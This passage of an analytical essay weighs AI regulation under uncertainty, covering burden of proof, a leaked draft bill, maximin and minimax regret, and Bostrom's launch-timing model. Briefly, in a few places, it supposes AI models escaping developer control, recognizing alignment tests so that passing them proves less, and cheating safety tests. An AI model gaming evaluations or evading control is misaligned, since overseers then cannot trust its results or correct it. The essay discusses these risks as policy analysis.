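The more of these signs an intervention has, the more justification it needs. They considered voluntary testing before release fairly mild and export controls on chips modest. Licenses for new models and restrictions on open models would need much more support. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic seems to have all three, at least if the government feared that other people would misuse the models.

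This improves on the 2024 footnote because the burden varies with the restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan also give practical reasons for keeping the burden high. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and competitors can match the best models within months, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions to get the same protection. Kapoor and Narayanan cite America's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually undid those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

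They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. They admit that the American government has done little of this so far and that the transition won't be smooth.

Their three signs suit misuse, the subject of the exchange, better than loss of control. If an AI escapes and causes a disaster by itself, there is no criminal to blame, and the developer is most directly responsible. Waiting for demonstrated harm also makes little sense when the harm is extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their 2024 essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. Resilience could still make it harder for an AI to gain power, but it could not help a society recover from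 extinction.

The signs also measure only how intrusive a policy is. Whether the policy is worth the intrusion depends on how bad and how likely the harm would be, so the argument about probabilities arises again.

### Who has to prove what in practice

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the bill the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion or include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

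The damage thresholds are low compared with the harm an AI catastrophe would do, so the word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose careful tests showed that a model had a 5% chance of escaping human control in the next three years. That would be an enormous risk, but a court could easily decide that it wasn't imminent. The government could therefore lose even if everyone accepted the 5% estimate, and reference class skeptics doubt that anyone could produce such an estimate.

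Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under the bill, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who test the models. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

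Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded to the complaint that this burden of proof was too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the power to stop a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses it. Cimino compared the process to emergency action over workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterward.

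Mowshowitz also observed that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company chose. I think this is the most serious defect in the draft. Anthropic would know far more about its own models than the Commerce Department would, yet the department would have to prove the case. Cimino said the company would revise the wording on state laws and was open to discussing the other criticisms.

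A company could also take on the burden itself by refusing to release any model that fell short of its own standards in alignment tests. Nobody would then have to prove that the model would cause a catastrophe, and the company could still release a later model that met the standards.

But a model may recognize an alignment test, so passing one is weaker evidence than failing one. The company would also set the standard and judge the result, and could lower the standard if a competitor got ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all while companies race for customers and investment.

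### Williams's responsible skeptic

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) offers a way to stay skeptical without treating unproved claims as false. He leans toward doubting that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become far more capable than people and transform the world shortly afterward. His reasons include that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. When the question is what to believe, this reasoning puts the burden of proof on people who expect superintelligence soon.

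But he thinks a responsible skeptic has to accept how fast AI is improving. Since 2024, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled every three to four months. He also mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic had found with Claude's help that month. A skeptic who denies that AI can do things it already does has not met their own burden of proof.

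Williams knows of no argument that rules out imminent superintelligence. He concludes that skeptics must accept that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. So a skeptic can consider imminent superintelligence unproved, or even improbable, and still want governments to prepare for it.

He also thinks the skeptical arguments show, at most, that AI will improve itself more slowly, have more uneven abilities, and change society more gradually than its most excited observers expect. The best of these arguments don't dispute the direction of change. A slower pace would give people more time to learn how to control advanced AI, but it wouldn't show that they will succeed.

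## Choosing between caution and carrying on

A government that can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe still has to choose between restricting AI development and letting it continue under present rules. Decision theorists have proposed methods for making such choices that require a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin, short for "maximize the minimum", picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces its study to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option available in the same circumstances. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules,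 which give the same answer only in special cases.

In one of those cases, with invented numbers, carrying on results in a loss of 1,000 if it leads to catastrophe and no loss otherwise. Restriction prevents the catastrophe but always results in a loss of 1.

| Option | Loss if carrying on would be catastrophic | Loss if carrying on would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Restrict | 1 | 1 |

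The worst loss is 1,000 from carrying on and 1 from restricting, so maximin favors restriction. Minimax regret does too, because a government that carries on has a regret of 999 if doing so is catastrophic, while a government that restricts has a regret of 1 if carrying on would have been safe.

Someone who does have a probability p of catastrophe can compare expected losses instead. Carrying on has an expected loss of 1,000p and restriction a loss of 1, so restriction is better when

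p > 1/1,000 = 0.1%

An optimist who accepts these losses and still wants to carry on has to show that the risk is below 0.1%. By the earlier formulas, that would take a record of 1,000 to 3,000 harmless cases.

Restriction looks good here mainly because it causes a loss of only 1. If the loss were c instead, maximin would favor restriction whenever c was below 1,000. Minimax regret would favor it when c was less than 1,000 − c, which means below 500. Expected loss would favor it when p was above c/1,000. So in this example, minimax regret leads to the same choice as minimizing expected loss with a 50% chance of catastrophe, and maximin to the same choice as treating catastrophe as certain. If restriction caused a loss of 400, both rules would still favor it, although its expected loss would be lower only if the risk were above 40%. A skeptic who thinks a 10% forecast is too weak to act on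 can hardly accept rules that lead to the same choices as a forecast of 50% or more.

Maximin and minimax regret do have one advantage over the principle of indifference, whose result depends on how someone lists the outcomes. The two rules depend only on the largest loss or regret, so dividing an outcome into smaller parts doesn't change their result.

Maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices in an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. A lake seems to be dying, and iron acetate might save it. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or the lake will die whatever people do. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink from the lake counts as a loss of 5. The worst case is a loss of 17 with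 the chemical and 12 without it, so under maximin the better choice is to leave the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so under minimax regret the better choice is to add it.

The counterpart to the third opinion in AI policy is that catastrophe may happen despite restriction, perhaps because another country builds the dangerous system. Restriction then loses 1,001 in the worst case, and carrying on loses 1,000. Under maximin, carrying on is now the better choice, because it avoids the extra loss of 1 if catastrophe happens either way. Under minimax regret, restriction is still better, because the maximum regrets remain 999 for carrying on and 1 for restriction. This may surprise people who think of maximin as the cautious rule, since it can rule out a small precaution simply because the precaution might fail.

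### Gardiner's conditions

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. One way to make this precise is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, but it is often too cautious. If one option brings a benefit of either 7 or 6 and another brings either 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

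In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting maximin to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

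Gardiner describes a choice between two gambles. The first ends in either winning $100 or being shot, and the second in either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

Reference class skeptics grant the first condition when they say that nobody can justify a probability of AI catastrophe. Extinction clearly satisfies the third, but the second is much harder to meet. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) points out that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If people lose almost nothing by taking a precaution, he adds, the principle is trivial, since of course they should take it.

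The fourth condition is awkward for skeptics who say that nobody can know the probability of AI catastrophe. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that far-fetched harms don't justify precaution. But as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is assigning it some probability, so these skeptics can't also call catastrophe too far-fetched to consider. Pessimists still have to show that it is realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that they might do so without estimating a probability, by giving scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, such as a coherent mechanism or a close analogy.

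Sunstein would replace the second condition with a rough weighing of how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what people would lose by avoiding it. If allowing a new technology could bring either a net benefit of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, compared with banning it, maximin would ban it. That seems foolish if society can easily bear the loss. A poor country that spent everything on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

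Even so, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when it would be imprudent to wait to learn more. He includes AI among his examples. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an earlier version of his view, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, to argue that governments may regulate AI without conclusive evidence that it poses an existential threat.

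### When restriction is dangerous too

Sunstein had long criticized stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation of any activity that might cause harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objected that every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The strong principle therefore forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between, so he faulted it for giving no guidance rather than bad guidance.

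The economist Alan Randall replied that this objection wrongly assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, when most versions mention only severe harm. He said it also wrongly assumes that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous, which was plainly untrue in many past cases, such as asbestos. Randall accepted that a precaution shouldn't leave people in more danger overall, but thought a sensible version of the principle could allow for this. The philosopher Daniel Steel defended a weaker version, which only rules out ways of deciding that lead to inaction whenever evidence is uncertain. A government that follows it can't refuse to act just because it has no probabilities to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

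Randall's reply works for asbestos but not so easily for AI, because some people believe restricting AI could also be catastrophic. We can add this possibility to the example as a third state, in which restriction causes a loss of 1,000 and carrying on causes none.

| Option | Carrying on is catastrophic | Neither is catastrophic | Restriction is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
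| Restrict | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The worst loss is now 1,000 for both options, so maximin favors neither. The largest regret is 999 for carrying on and 1,000 for restriction, so minimax regret favors carrying on. Maximin would favor it too if we had added the ordinary loss from restriction to the disaster, for a total of 1,001, but a difference of 1 in 1,000 is too small to decide the future of AI under either rule.

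Write p for the probability that carrying on is catastrophic and q for the probability that restriction is. The expected losses are

Carry on: 1,000p

Restrict: 1 × (1 − q) + 1,000q = 1 + 999q

Restriction is better when p exceeds q by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. If p is 2% and q is 0.5%, carrying on loses 20 and restriction loses about 6. If the two percentages are swapped, carrying on loses 5 and restriction loses about 21.

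A government has to judge whether caution or carrying on is more likely to end in disaster. This is easier than estimating either probability, since someone can be confident that one is greater than the other without a number for either. But reference class skepticism applies to the risk from caution as much as to the risk from carrying on. Anyone can imagine a way for a precaution to end in disaster, so Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic has to apply to both options.

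One way to compare caution with carrying on is to ask which is less familiar. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin about choosing between a well-understood option and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis limited to known risks will make the less understood option look better than it is. Building machines more capable than people seems less familiar than a modest restriction such as a license, which is a reason to favor the restriction over carrying on. But a worldwide ban with inspectors in every large data center would be unfamiliar too.

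### Nonproliferation as the second disaster

Narayanan and Kapoor give one reason to take the third column seriously. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can get powerful AI, would make catastrophic risks worse in the long run. Besides the dangers of relying on a few models, they worry that governments counting on nonproliferation might neglect other defenses, so that the theft of a single model could leave everyone exposed.

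Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation encourages developers to centralize control in ways that make AI more powerful. A company that doesn't trust its users may have the model itself screen requests for safety, and give it more access to private data, such as a user's search history, to help it detect malicious questions. They see a paradox here, since an AI with more autonomy and access is closer to the machine the policy was meant to prevent.

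These mechanisms are realistic, but most of the resulting harms are much smaller than the 1,000 in the table. A monopoly in AI or a wave of cyberattacks on a widely used model would be bad, but people could recover from either. A restriction would belong in the third column only if it caused a catastrophe that carrying on would have avoided. The argument about autonomy comes closest, though governments could limit both who builds powerful AI and how much autonomy it gets.

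Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation can't work, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training is getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. This partly conflicts with their worry about concentration, since a restriction that stops no one doesn't concentrate power. Both objections can hold if honest companies obey the law and criminals don't. But this second objection mainly suggests that restriction would be useless, as in the case where the lake dies anyway, rather than catastrophic.

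### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a different reason to fear delay. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition, which here is ordinary human mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse aging. Refusing to build it would therefore not be safe for people alive today.

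His simplest model counts only their remaining years of life. Without superintelligence, he assumes an average of 40. If it succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching it immediately is better than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

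which means that x can be as high as 97%.

Maximin and minimax regret lead to opposite choices here. The worst result of launching is zero years and the worst result of never launching is 40, so the maximin choice is never to launch. But someone who launches and fails regrets losing 40 years, while someone who refuses when launching would have worked regrets losing 1,360, so the minimax regret choice is to launch. If success would extend life to only 60 years, the regret from wrongly refusing falls to 20 years, and the minimax regret choice is also not to launch. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 33%.

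Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how much good superintelligence would do, which also has no reference class. The daily death toll is well documented, but it counts against delay only if superintelligence would have prevented those deaths. To be consistent, anyone who doubts predictions of catastrophe because they lack a reference class must also doubt predictions that superintelligence would save these lives.

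That doubt weakens Bostrom's case less than one might expect. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a launch which doesn't kill everyone would extend life to 1,400 years, and that otherwise people would live 40 years as before. Life expectancy after such a launch would be

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 ≈ 54

years, so launching would still be worth a 25% risk of killing everyone. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people who assign an almost unlimited cost to extinction are repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. A 1% chance of living for 1,400 years raises the same suspicion.

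Bostrom doesn't think that the only choice is between now and never. Safety research can lower the risk while people wait, but some of them die in the meantime. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more expected life than the year's deaths would cost. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate now, m₁ for the rate after success, and r for the rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date implies launching once the risk has fallen to

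(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the threshold is

(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 0.19

or 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine years to fall that far, while a risk that starts at 15% justifies no delay at all. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3%.

In his more detailed models, research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore tends to favor an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

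Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis, in which a planner would accept a 19% chance of killing everyone, counts only people who already exist, not the future generations who would never be born. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would affect the best timing. He also says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

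The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds these disclaimers too convenient, since readers will take the paper as advice to hurry. He cares about future generations and expects many others do too. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand, and he would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest on this point, because patients agree to an operation and risk only their own life.

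Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to secret military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively afterward. Or a short pause might become a permanent ban. Most of these risks depend on how a government designs the pause, so they count more against a careless pause than against pausing at all.

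### Policies that help either way

When nobody knows how high the risk from AI is, a government can look for policies that do some good whatever the level. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander wanted policies that would also help if it is high.

The 2025 essay comes closer to this symmetrical test. It asks governments to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. It also explains why a compromise between the two camps won't work, because controlling a superintelligence might require concentrating power over AI, while protecting people from ordinary misuse and monopoly requires spreading that power out.

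Narayanan and Kapoor's general strategy is resilience, which they divide into four categories of policy. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets. Another builds the capacity to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more. A third provides direct protections, including early warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They describe these three as "no regret" policies, which will help whatever happens with AI.

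The label is fair as long as the policies don't take money or attention from something more urgent. An early warning system is useful against both criminals who use AI and an AI that escapes its developer. But a warning is of little use to a government that can't stop what it has been warned about.

The last category, by contrast, includes promoting competition (partly through open model releases), making AI widely available to defenders, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these policies will help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing them "cautiously" for now, while making governments better prepared to change course.

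By the essay's own test, these policies fail, since they may do harm if its main assumption is wrong. So the recommendation seems to depend on a judgment that the assumption is probably right. We can work out how confident that judgment has to be. Suppose openness brings a benefit of 1 if AI stays normal. If AI becomes superintelligent, openness raises the chance of a catastrophe costing 1,000 by an amount d. With a probability s of superintelligence, openness is worthwhile when

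(1 − s) × 1 > s × 1,000 × d

| Increase in the chance of catastrophe (d) | Openness is worthwhile if superintelligence is less likely than |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 0.1% |
| 1 percentage point | 9% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 50% |
| None | Any probability |

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nonproliferation is infeasible. If powerful AI will spread whatever governments do, releasing models openly adds little danger, so d is close to zero. They can then recommend openness without saying how likely superintelligence is. This is probably the best interpretation of their position, since they refuse to give probabilities of catastrophe.

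But the infeasibility claim would have to hold almost without exception. If restrictions could keep the most dangerous models from even a few more people for a few important years, d would not be zero, and the recommendation would need a limit on s after all. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say openness might make control harder, so they don't treat d as zero. The claim is at least easier to check than a forecast of extinction, because governments have tried to restrict many technologies and researchers can measure how long others take to copy a leading model.

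### Reversible choices and waiting to learn

Being ready to change course makes the policies in the fourth category less risky, but some more than others. A government that sets up several competing regulators can merge them later, but nobody can recall an open model once people around the world have copied it. Changing course therefore helps least with the category's most debated policy, allowing open models. A government could still keep a mistake from growing by stopping future releases.

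A reversible choice is valuable when people expect to learn something before they have to commit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that carrying on leads to a loss of 1,000, and that a permanent ban would cost 100 in lost benefits. Carrying on has an expected loss of 50, so it beats the ban. But suppose a one-year pause costs 1 and reveals for certain whether AI is dangerous. The government can then impose the ban only if it needs to, and its expected loss is

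1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6

which is far better than either permanent choice. If the pause reveals nothing, the government has paid 1 for no benefit and faces the same decision as before. The case for a pause therefore depends less on the exact risk than on what people would do with the time.

"Waiting for more information" is as ambiguous as "the status quo". It can mean postponing regulation while companies build AI, or postponing development while researchers study it. Postponing regulation is better if most of the knowledge comes from building and mistakes can be corrected, but postponing development is better if a mistake could be final.

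*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both kinds of learning in one economic model. People learn about a technology by developing it, which is risky if they can't undo it, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. But the paper judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because stronger models have since caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about what people would have lost by pausing. However, the signatories didn't know how things would turn out, and a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was small.

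A pause may also be more useful later. Bostrom expects the best safety research to require the finished system, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out when this justifies delaying a pause. Pausing later can be better than pausing now only if stronger models make safety research more productive and what researchers learned from earlier models would have lost much of its value. Even then, the world goes without the extra protection until the pause begins. A government that plans to pause just before the dangerous model also has to recognize that model in time.

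Bostrom's model of safety tests shows what a good plan might look like. The planner doesn't know how dangerous a new system is and regards seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. As safety work proceeds, the system takes a series of tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The model also assumes that the system can't cheat by recognizing the tests.

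### What both camps support

In the joint article that Asterisk published in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* found several policies they all supported, without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. The forecasters thought AI able to do virtually everything people can do would more likely than not arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it anytime soon. Both sides agreed that if such AI were developed and deployed within a decade, it would not be a normal technology.

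They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that tests often miss failures. They therefore wanted more alignment research, as well as control methods that don't depend on alignment. They thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. In particular, current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies or government decisions.

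Both groups wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. They thought independent auditors should test the systems during and after training, the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers, and governments should hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use AI and everyone can learn from its failures.

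Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement. But they agreed that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for it.

Nearly all these policies would impose little burden compared with a ban, and a government could reverse most of them. Several would also produce the evidence that both sides lack. Both a skeptic who rejects every estimate of the risk and someone who puts it at 20% can support these policies without contradicting themselves.

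The two groups still disagreed about whether the policies would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expected other methods of control to manage AI's effects even if alignment remained imperfect, but the forecasters expected those methods to fail against AI much more capable than people. The article recommends that governments watch for a secret intelligence explosion but gives no advice on what to do if they find one.
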